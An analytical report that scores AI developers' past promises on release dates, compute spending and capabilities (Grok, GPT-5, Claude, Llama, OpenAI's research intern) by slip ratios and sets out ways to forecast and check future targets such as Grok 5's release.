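| Speaker and model | Date of promise | Target | What happened | Slip (days) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Grok 2 | March 2024 | May 2024 | Released 13 August 2024 | 74 | About 2 |
| Musk, Grok 2 (revised) | 1 July 2024 | August 2024 | Released 13 August 2024 | −18 | 0.70 |
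| Musk, start of training on Grok 3's cluster | By 10 July 2024 | July 2024 | Started by 22 July 2024 | −9 | About 0.6 |
| Musk, Grok 3 | 1 July 2024 | End of 2024 | Released 17 February 2025 | 48 | 1.26 |
| Musk, Grok 3 (revised) | 13 February 2025 | Within two weeks | Released 17 February 2025 | −10 | 0.29 |
| Musk, Grok 3.5 | 29 April 2025 | Following week | Never released | – | – |
| Musk, Grok 4 | 27 June 2025 | Just after 4 July (read as by 11 July) | Released 9 July 2025 | −2 | 0.86 |
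| Musk, Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Unreleased | Over 341 | Over 3.2 |
| Musk, Grok 5 (revised) | 14 November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Unreleased | Over 251 | Over 2.8 |
| Musk, Grok 4.5 | 5 June 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | Released around 12 July 2026 | About 22 | About 2.5 |
| Musk, 2-trillion-parameter model | Summer 2026 | August 2026 | Probably Grok 4.7, released 21 September | 21 | – |
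| Musk, Grok 4.7 (revised) | Before 12 September 2026 | 12 September 2026 | Released 21 September 2026 | 9 | – |
| Musk, start of RL on Grok 4.8 | 14 September 2026 | Same week | Started by 10 November 2026 | Up to 51 | Up to 9.5 |
| Altman, o3-mini | 20 December 2024 | Around the end of January 2025 | Released 31 January 2025 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI, o3 | By February 2025 | February or March 2025 | Released 16 April 2025 | 16 | – |
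| Altman, o3 (revised) | 4 April 2025 | A couple of weeks | Released 16 April 2025 | −2 | 0.86 |
| Altman, GPT-5 | 4 April 2025 | A few months | Released 7 August 2025 | 34 | 1.37 |
| Altman, GPT-5 (revised) | 18 June 2025 | Summer 2025 | Released 7 August 2025 | −46 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI, open-weight model | Spring 2025 | June 2025 | Released 5 August 2025 | 36 | – |
| Altman, open-weight model (revised) | 10 June 2025 | Later in the summer | Released 5 August 2025 | −48 | 0.54 |
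| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 June 2024 | End of 2024 | Released 4 November 2024 | −57 | 0.71 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku (revised) | 22 October 2024 | October 2024 | Released 4 November 2024 | 4 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Opus | 20 June 2024 | End of 2024 | Never released | – | – |
| Google, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6 December 2023 | Early 2024 | Released 8 February 2024 | −52 | 0.55 |
| Zuckerberg, Llama 4 | 30 October 2024 | Early 2025 | First models released 5 April 2025 | 5 | 1.03 |
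| Baidu, ERNIE 4.5 as an open model | 14 February 2025 | 30 June 2025 | Released 30 June 2025 | 0 | 1.00 |
| iFlytek, Spark 3.0 | 6 May 2023 | 24 October 2023 | Released 24 October 2023 | 0 | 1.00 |

### The Grok series

Musk's promises about Grok make the longest series from any developer. The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024) covers the first few. In July 2024, Musk moved Grok 2 from May to August, promised Grok 3 by the end of the year, and said training on a new cluster of 100,000 H100s would begin that month. Grok 2 came out in August, and on 22 July he announced that training on the cluster had begun. Grok 3 came out seven weeks late. He had been less sure of that date than his posts suggested, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in an August interview that Grok 3 would be out in 2024 "if we're lucky", but "end of year" was the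 version people remembered.

Musk promised subscribers an early version of Grok 3.5 for the following week, but xAI never released a model by that name. It released Grok 4 in July instead. The length of the delay depends on whether the two were the same project. If they were, the promise was 59 days late, with a slip ratio of 5.9.

Release-date targets became more frequent in 2026. On 5 June, Musk set a mid-June target for the 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok 4.5, according to Tech Times, and the model came out in July. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) puts the Grok 4.5 release about a month before Grok 4.6, which came out on 12 August. The slip ratio of 2.5 is therefore approximate, and would be higher if "mid-June" meant 15 June.

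Musk had also promised a 2-trillion-parameter model for August. Grok 4.6 came out that month but doesn't seem to be that model. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company built it from Grok 4.5 with a longer round of supplemental training. Grok 4.7 is a better candidate because SpaceXAI describes its base model as new and larger, but its launch page gives no parameter count, so the match is a guess. A forecaster who counted any August release as a success would have scored this promise as kept.

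The same distinction matters for a promise Musk made on 28 June. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that he planned to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, explains that AI companies often reuse a base model across several releases, as xAI did with Grok 4.6. In the five months from July to November, at most two of xAI's flagship models, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, could count towards the promise, and Grok 4.5 had finished pretraining before Musk made it. The table omits this promise because Musk named no model in it.

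Grok 5 has missed two release dates. Musk said in August 2025 that it would be out by the end of that year, then in November moved it to the first quarter of 2026. He has given no firm date since. In November 2026 he said Grok 5 would surpass a rival in another two or three months, but that isn't a release date, so it isn't in the table.

Grok 5's size target is also unresolved. 新智元 reports that nobody has officially published the model's final size or training compute, and that the target of 6 trillion parameters would be double the size of the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. If that comparison is right, the older models had about 3 trillion. Grok 4.5 has about 1.5 trillion, and Musk gave 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8, so xAI spent 2026 working mainly on smaller models than it sold in 2025, while customers waited for the largest ones it had announced.

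The plan for Grok 5 appears to have changed. xAI said in January 2026 that the model was in training. If that run were still going in December, it would have lasted about 11 months, longer than the 8.6-month limit that Emberson and Edelman calculated. It seems more likely that xAI has restarted or substantially altered the run. In August, about four months after the revised date, Musk told investors that he planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had gathered in 25 years.

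### OpenAI, Anthropic and others

OpenAI looks more punctual than xAI partly because Altman waited longer before naming dates. GPT-5 was the obvious next name after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but for two years he gave no release date specific enough to check. In October 2024 he told Reddit users, correctly, that OpenAI would release nothing called GPT-5 that year. In February 2025 he gave the timing for GPT-5 as "months". His first usable estimate came on 4 April, when he said it would be released in a few months.

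GPT-5 came out just over four months after Altman said it would arrive in "a few months". It was 34 days late if "a few" means three, and three days late if it means four. His later estimate, "this summer", was easy to meet. If OpenAI had publicly adopted the mid-2024 date that Microsoft reportedly expected for Orion, GPT-5 would have been more than a year late. That date became public only through press reports, so it isn't counted against OpenAI in the table.

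When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised to release Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model, and Claude 3.5 Opus, the large one, later that year. Haiku came out that year but missed a second, narrower target date by four days. Claude 3.5 Opus never came out, and Anthropic eventually stopped mentioning it in its developer documentation. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished training the model but decided that releasing it made little economic sense. If Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, counts as the promised model, the slip is 142 days and the ratio is 1.73.

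The two Chinese companies released their models on the exact dates they had announced. In February 2025, the search company Baidu promised to release ERNIE 4.5 as an open model on 30 June. It had launched the model as a service in March, so in June it mainly had to publish existing files. When the speech-recognition company iFlytek announced its Spark model in May 2023, it scheduled upgrades for 9 June, 15 August and 24 October, and it released a new version on each date.

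iFlytek could do this because the timetable fixed only the release dates, not the size or training compute of each version. A company can almost always ship whatever it has on the appointed day. iFlytek had also promised that Spark would match or beat ChatGPT by October, which is a claim about ability and much harder to settle. Both Chinese records show that developers can keep dates several months away, but neither says much about a date for a model of a stated size.

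### Compute and spending targets

Targets for compute and spending are often further ahead than release dates, and developers rarely publish the outcome. To compare dollars with FLOP, a forecaster can estimate what it would cost to rent the chips:

cost = training compute / (speed of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 each. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic would lower this cost. Including salaries, data and failed experiments would raise it a lot.

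| Target | What outsiders know of the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2023: a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and $1 billion of spending over 18 months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, or very roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Compute probably reached |
| Suleyman, September 2023: Inflection's models 100 times larger than the frontier within 18 months | Its last frontier model used 40% of GPT-4's compute | Under 1% of the target |
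| Suleyman, September 2023: models 1,000 times larger within three years | No confirmed model at 10^27 FLOP, about 48 times GPT-4 | Probably under 5% of the target |
| Amodei, April 2024: models then in training cost closer to $1 billion | Grok 3's compute would cost about $0.5 billion to rent | Perhaps half |
| Amodei, April 2024: $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under $0.14 billion of chip time | Under 3% for those models |
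| Musk, July 2024: 100,000 H100s for Grok 3 | xAI built and used the cluster | Met |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024: almost 10 times as much compute for Llama 4 as for Llama 3 | Behemoth needed about 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B | About one seventh |

TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's 2023 target from an investor document. In it, Anthropic proposed a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the best AI of the time. Anthropic wrote that 10^25 FLOP was several orders of magnitude more than the largest existing models had used. But GPT-4, which was already on sale, had used twice that amount by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic probably couldn't have known this, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed its compute. Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore put Anthropic level with its main competitor rather than far ahead of it. The $1 billion was Anthropic's planned spending over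 18 months, not the price of a single run.

Mustafa Suleyman was running the start-up Inflection AI when he gave his multiples on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. A thousandfold increase in three years requires compute to grow tenfold a year, and a hundredfold increase in 18 months requires more than twentyfold a year. Epoch AI put the actual growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. Six months after the podcast, Suleyman left for Microsoft with most of his staff and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier, so the company-specific target failed for a reason that no calculation about chips would have predicted.

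Suleyman's industry-wide target looks more accurate if "larger" includes progress in algorithms. If better methods triple the effect of each operation every year, they multiply it by 27 over three years. A 37-fold increase in physical compute over GPT-4 would then have the effect of a thousandfold increase. That would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the largest runs that outsiders suspect have taken place. But Suleyman was talking about the size of the models, and he tied his shorter-term target to Inflection's own stock of chips.

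Zuckerberg's target is the clearest miss, because Meta published most of the numbers needed to check it. He told investors that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times the compute of Llama 3. Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, needed only about 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, assuming Meta used all the tokens it had prepared. Meta released the smaller Llama 4 models only five days after the end of March, so the programme was nearly on time if judged by release date alone.

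### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Amodei's dollar figures were harder to check until 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute, that some models had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

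The total appears to cover all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, notes that McCandlish had confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning (RL). RL has become a large part of training, so a figure for pretraining alone would have been a poor measure of the resources used to train the finished model.

At $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, most of these models cost far less than the $5 billion to $10 billion that Amodei had expected for 2025 and 2026. The gap could be narrower than it looks, because Amodei was describing the industry, not promising what Anthropic would spend, and he may have included more than the rent for the final run. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute. At that rate, a $140 million run would be part of a research compute budget of about $1.5 billion. That is still well below $5 billion, so a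 difference in accounting can't explain the whole gap.

"Most" also allows for exceptions, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. He suggested that Fable 5 might have used 3 × 10^26, which would cost about $420 million on the same assumptions. He also guessed that the run Anthropic had postponed to January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10^27, which would cost about $2.1 billion on H100s. Anthropic may therefore pass $1 billion two or three years after Amodei expected models at that price.

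Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and now thought that at least some had used less than 10^26. An error of a factor of three or more, from someone who makes such estimates in detail, shows how little one can infer about a particular run from prices and chip counts. It also gives some idea of the error to expect in a forecast based only on an announced budget.

The disclosure doesn't show that other companies' models are equally small. According to IT之家, McCandlish believed that Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledged that he couldn't see their figures. Anthropic stood to both gain and lose from the argument. It supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering regulatory thresholds to 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more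 than most developers, and he said that publishing the data hurt Anthropic competitively.

A frontier model can be released on time even if its developer misses the compute target. Better algorithms let Anthropic release stronger models without the huge runs that Amodei had described. Kaplan says pretraining loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a loss target would probably be more informative to outsiders than a spending target, but no developer in either table announced a loss target.

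### Which dates held

| Group of dated promises | Number | Late or unmet | Median slip (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one month ahead | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| One to four months ahead | 7 | 2 | −18 |
| More than four months ahead | 8 | 5 | 27 |
| Distance unknown | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| First date for a model or stage | 19 | 12 | 21 |
| Revised date | 8 | 3 | −6 |
| Musk | 13 | 9 | About 22 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 3 | 0 |
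| All other developers | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 27 | 15 | 5 |

Overall, 56% of promises were late, near the bottom of the 50% to 75% range suggested by the product surveys. The median promise was only five days late. An average would be meaningless, because three of the 18 models in the table have never appeared or are more than eight months overdue. Staged-decision models predict this pattern, but a fixed-endpoint model with a skewed random delay could also produce it.

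Half of the eight promises made less than a month ahead failed, which is surprising because the models should have been nearly ready. But Musk made six of them, and he chose very tight dates, so the slip ratio is large when he misses one. Grok 4.8 has the highest ratio in the table, at up to 9.5, with a slip of about seven weeks. Grok 3 slipped by almost the same number of days, but its ratio is only 1.26.

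Revised dates were more accurate than first dates, probably because developers set them later in the work and often made them vaguer. OpenAI's revised target of "later in the summer" allowed more than three months to release a model that was already close to completion. Grok 5 is the main example of why a revised date shouldn't be trusted just because it is newer.

Whether developers met a target depended more on the kind of target than on how far ahead they set it. They missed 14 of the 25 release dates, usually by days or weeks. They met one of the two dates for a stage of training. They seem to have met only two of the seven compute and spending targets, and they fell short of several others by a factor of ten or more.

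These results depend heavily on Musk, who made 13 of the 27 dated promises and nine of the 15 that failed. Without his promises, the share that were late falls from 56% to 43%, or to 50% if only first dates are counted. His dates were late more often than everyone else's, 69% of the time, but the sample is small. If all 27 promises had been equally likely to fail, he would still have had at least nine of the failures about one time in six. That calculation assumes the promises are independent, but they aren't, because several concern the same model.

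The Information noted at the end of 2025 that Musk had a long record of aggressive deadlines, and that he missed promises that year about robots and driverless taxis as well as AI models. His AI dates therefore reflect a habit he brought from his other businesses, and forecasters shouldn't apply his slip ratios to Anthropic or Google. The 14 promises from other developers are a fairer guide to those two companies, but the sample is very small and half of it came from OpenAI.

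## Capability targets against what happened

A model's release date is public, but the date a system reaches an ability depends on how people define the ability, how they measure it and when they declare that the system has reached it.

OpenAI's figures for its own research agents show how much the date of meeting a capability target depends on the success rate required. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. If the rate rose steadily, it passed 30% in mid-May and 40% in late August, and would have reached 50% in late November. A company that treats 30% as success can therefore announce the ability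 six months before one that requires 50%, even if their agents are equally good.

### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki set dates for two capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In a post the next day, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman called these "internal goals" and added that OpenAI "may totally fail". The Information described Pachocki's version as a "very specific prediction". These three descriptions imply quite different probabilities, so outsiders can't tell how confident OpenAI was.

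The descriptions of the two systems also changed. The Decoder reported Pachocki's livestream remarks, and TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes him describing the later system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), he gave a task length for the intern. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal.

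| Date | Intern, due September 2026 | Researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, livestream | Speeds up human research significantly | Runs independent research projects with full autonomy |
| October 2025, Altman's post | Runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | "True automated AI researcher" |
| March 2026, Pachocki | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | – |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

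OpenAI kept the task length that Pachocki gave in March. It added that the tasks are well defined and that a person directs the work, which most people would expect of an intern. But the final definition leaves out the GPUs and the significant acceleration of research. As evidence of acceleration, OpenAI offered only that many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

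The declaration came 24 days before the end of September, which gives a slip ratio of 0.93 when measured like a release date. This ratio reflects only the timing of the announcement, because OpenAI did not say when its agents first met the definition.

The best-known evidence is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, often from several agents working at once, and that it doesn't establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and the median researcher's daily use had risen from just over $600 to $2,400 at list prices. Those increases mostly measure how quickly researchers were starting more agents. Experiments per active experimenter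 also reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown too.

Success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months involved at least one human intervention.

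OpenAI's text gave no figure for tasks lasting several days, but the October results allow a rough estimate. Agents working unaided completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If success keeps falling by the same proportion each time the task doubles in length, they would complete about 20% of tasks lasting three working days, or 24 hours. If it falls by that proportion with every three extra hours, they would complete about 7%. Human direction, which the definition allows, would raise both figures. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so even 7% would satisfy it.

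Agents' success rates vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If researchers first delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, then learned to make four in five of them training-run checks, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better delegation may explain part of the increase.

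OpenAI was fairly open about such limits. It called its measurements preliminary and expected research as a whole to speed up less than the individual figures suggested, because the tasks agents do worst would take up more of researchers' time. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. In interviews for OpenAI's follow-up in November, staff complained about the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said agents had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, however.

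### Who decides that a company has succeeded

The day after the declaration, Gear Live (2026), a technology site, objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded the result. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman had already said in the livestream that OpenAI would build a true automated researcher and "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

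OpenAI probably has a system that can sometimes finish a well-defined task lasting several days with some help. Self-grading matters more for the choice of standard, because OpenAI could pick one that its agents already met, and a company that wants to look advanced has a reason to choose a low standard.

Anthropic had the opposite incentive in 2026, because reaching a threshold for automated research would have been a warning sign. In a document published in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, saw the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was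 low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR also made its own estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. With errors of that size, nobody can say in which month the speed-up passed two:

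error in the date ≈ error in the measurement / monthly change in the measurement

If the speed-up grew by 0.1 a month, an error of 0.5 would move the date by five months. OpenAI's definition of an intern is less precise than a factor of two, so its date is even less certain.

### Other dated abilities

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines. On the most generous reading, the deadline is the end of March 2027.

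Mathematics comes closest to that standard. In October 2026 OpenAI published results from an internal model on long-standing open problems, and it withdrew only three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Progress towards working alone is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included an index in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the index relied partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's expectation could still fail if other disciplines have to match mathematics, and the company named nobody to decide whether it was met.

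Musk has repeatedly predicted AI that is smarter than any human. In March 2024 he wrote that this would probably happen in 2025. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. The second statement implies that the first prediction was wrong, so judging it doesn't require an agreed test of intelligence. In the almost two years between the statements, the predicted date slipped by one to two years.

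OpenAI was too cautious in at least one case. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and, with fair confidence, of more significant ones from 2028. OpenAI's own mathematics results went well beyond the first prediction and arguably met the second early.

| Statement | Concerns | Due | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
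| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any single human | The field | End of 2025 | Missed, judging by Musk's later prediction |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | The field | End of March 2027 | Open, strongest evidence in mathematics |
| Musk, 2025: about a 10% chance that Grok 5 achieves AGI | One model | No date | Untestable until release |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | The company | End of September 2026 | Declared reached by OpenAI |
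| OpenAI, November 2025: very small discoveries | The field | End of 2026 | Exceeded |
| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any human | The field | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025: automated researcher | The company | End of March 2028 | Open |

A forecast about the field comes true if any company succeeds, so it should be right more often than a company's target for itself. Anthropic's statement, for example, could prove correct without any new Anthropic model. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of reaching an ability by a given date. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The real figure would be lower, because developers use similar methods and tend to get stuck on the same problems. But a company has more control over its own target, since it can move staff and chips towards it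 or change how the target is defined.

### Why an ability rarely points to one training run

A forecaster who treated the research intern as a model due at the end of September 2026 could count backwards as in the fixed-endpoint calculation. Two months of testing and an 8.6-month run would put the start of training in mid-November 2025. But there may have been no such run, because OpenAI had promised a system with a certain ability and did not tie its declaration to one model. Between the livestream and the declaration, it released several models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers' agents improved throughout.

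Reinforcement learning (RL) can give a model a new ability without a new pretraining run. According to The Decoder, o1, o3 and o4-mini were based on GPT-4o, and they were much better than it at long problems. Epoch AI compared several trend lines on four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of the measures, apparently because of such reasoning models.

Capabilities can sometimes improve without further training. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense a long history so that it could continue working. Research agents can also improve when engineers give them better tools or researchers learn which tasks to delegate to them.

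The link is also weak in the other direction, since a delayed training run does not necessarily delay the capability. OpenAI declared its intern goal reached less than seven weeks after it paused RL on its latest models. A forecaster could not infer that summer's disruption to training from the date of the declaration, although OpenAI described the disruption in the same post.

A forecaster can at best spread the probability of OpenAI reaching its March 2028 goal over several models. Zhang and colleagues count four to six releases a year from leading developers, so OpenAI might release five to eight models by then. If one of them will reach the goal and all are equally likely to do so, each has a 12% to 20% chance. This estimate also assumes that the goal will be reached through a new model. Musk's remark about Grok 5 names a single model, but nobody can test its ability until xAI finishes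 it.

### Making the March 2028 target checkable

The researcher target is vaguer than the intern target was. In 2025 Pachocki promised full autonomy, while OpenAI's 2026 wording describes a system working under human supervision. The two may be compatible, since human researchers have supervisors too, but a system that needs approval for every experiment would fit only the 2026 wording. Kahn understands the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human involvement, but a forecast would need to quantify "less".

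An outside group could test this on research projects that people have finished but not published, so that the system could not have learned the answers in training. Each project should have taken a skilled researcher at least a month. The system would get a fixed computing budget and no help after the initial instructions, and specialists would judge the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. If the system succeeded on half the projects, the 95% margin of error would be about 31 percentage points with ten projects and about 10 points with 100 projects.

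An early version of part of this test already exists. OpenRSI, a research community, is building an index that gives agents real model-development projects and uses fixed programs to score them against the human methods they start from. One pretraining task uses 18,432 H100-hours per run, or about $37,000 at $2 an hour, which a large developer can afford but would find expensive to repeat many times. Fixed checks work well for improving a known method, but they can't show whether an agent chooses worthwhile questions. Human judges would still have to compare its proposals with researchers' proposals.

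A separate test should check whether the system speeds up research inside OpenAI. Surveys are a poor way to measure this. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions provided little evidence about risk. OpenAI could instead randomly assign projects to teams with either the new system or the previous one, then have an outside evaluator compare the results. METR's work at Anthropic was not a controlled experiment of this kind.

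The evaluator would also need permission to publish. METR's evaluators could state their main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. OpenAI could protect its methods and still agree beforehand to publish the success rate, the number of human interventions and every failed project.

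OpenAI would have to settle the definition before any of these tests. If it waits until early 2028, when it knows what its agents can do, an outside evaluator could confirm the measurements but couldn't determine whether OpenAI had kept its 2025 promise.

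## Making and scoring a forecast from a target

On 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. A forecaster can turn that remark into a probability of release by any given date, then score the forecast when the date arrives. The forecasts below start from 7 December, when 新智元 reported that xAI was still testing several versions of Grok 4.8.

### Settling what counts as a release

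Musk was talking about ability, so the forecaster first has to choose an event that outsiders can check. Prediction markets on Grok 5 have already had to choose such events. Their contracts pay $1 if a specified event happens, so a price of 14 cents implies a chance of roughly 14%.

ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026) reproduces the rules of one such market, on Kalshi. To count as released, Grok 5 must be available to the public outside a closed beta, though xAI may limit access to an expensive subscription. ClearMarket's *Grok 5 released by December 31?* reproduces the rules of a second market, on Polymarket, which accept an open beta. They also accept a model with a different name if people recognise it as a successor to Grok 4 and see the step as comparable to that from Grok 2 to Grok 3. ClearMarket gives each set of rules a C for clarity because neither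 specifies what happens if sources conflict.

A forecaster can avoid most arguments over scoring by asking a stricter question: can any member of the public use a model called Grok 5, paying if necessary, by the end of 31 March 2027? The forecaster then asks the same question about 30 June.

### Three forecasts for Grok 5

Taken at face value, "two or three months" ends on 10 February 2027 at the latest. The chance of release is then 100% for both the end of March and the end of June.

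The second forecast stretches the announced time by Musk's past slip ratios. He allowed up to 92 days. The end of March is 141 days after his remark and the end of June is 232, so

ratio needed for March = 141 / 92 = 1.53

ratio needed for June = 232 / 92 = 2.52

Nine of Musk's earlier release promises have a usable result. Eight have ratios of 0.29, 0.70, 0.86, 1.26, about 2, about 2.5, over 2.8 and over 3.2, and the ninth was for Grok 3.5, which never came out. The forecaster can drop the 0.29 because it would have put Grok 5 on sale by 6 December, which did not happen. Of the remaining eight promises, three have ratios below 1.53 and five have ratios below 2.52, which gives a probability of 38% for March and 63% for June.

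These percentages depend heavily on which promises are counted and how they are read. The June figure counts Grok 4.5, whose ratio of about 2.5 only just qualifies. If Musk's "mid-June" meant 15 June, the ratio was about 3.7 and the June forecast falls to 50%. *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reported on 28 July that Musk expected the model around 7 August. It came out on 12 August, a ratio of about 1.5. This promise is not among the nine, and adding it raises the two forecasts to 44% and 67%. Including every developer's promises would raise them to 70% and 80%, but Musk has been late more often than the other developers.

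A staged forecast starts from what xAI still has to do. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported that in September Musk expected a clear improvement from Grok 4.8, thought Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and thought Grok 5 might surpass everything. Almost three months later, Grok 4.8 was still in testing. To keep to the November timing, xAI would have to finish or skip two models by mid-February, so its chances of passing the first two gates should be modest.

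| Gate | Chance of passing at each attempt | Delay after a failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining has produced a good enough base model | 50% | 3 months | xAI has not confirmed that pretraining is over, and Grok 3 took about three months to train |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the model good enough to launch as Grok 5 | 50% | 2 months | The rival that Musk wants to beat keeps improving |
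| Final tests and launch | 80% | 1 month | Grok 4.7 missed its last date by nine days |

Suppose also that each failure carries a 5% chance that xAI drops the model or sells it under another name. These numbers are judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones. If every gate goes well, release comes on 10 February. With *a* failures at the first gate, *b* at the second and *c* at the third,

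probability = 0.2 × 0.475^(*a* + *b*) × 0.19^*c*

delay in months = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*

The 0.2 is the chance of passing all three gates on the first attempt. The other two numbers are the chances of failing a gate and carrying on. Adding up the combinations gives the forecast.

| Date | Chance that Grok 5 is out |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2027 | 20% |
| 10 March | 24% |
| 10 April | 34% |
| 10 May | 45% |
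| 10 June | 52% |
| Ever, under that name | 90% |

The three methods therefore give very different answers for March, though the last two both put the median in early June.

| Forecast on 7 December 2026 | By 31 March 2027 | By 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced date at face value | 100% | 100% |
| Stretched by Musk's slip ratios | 38% | 63% |
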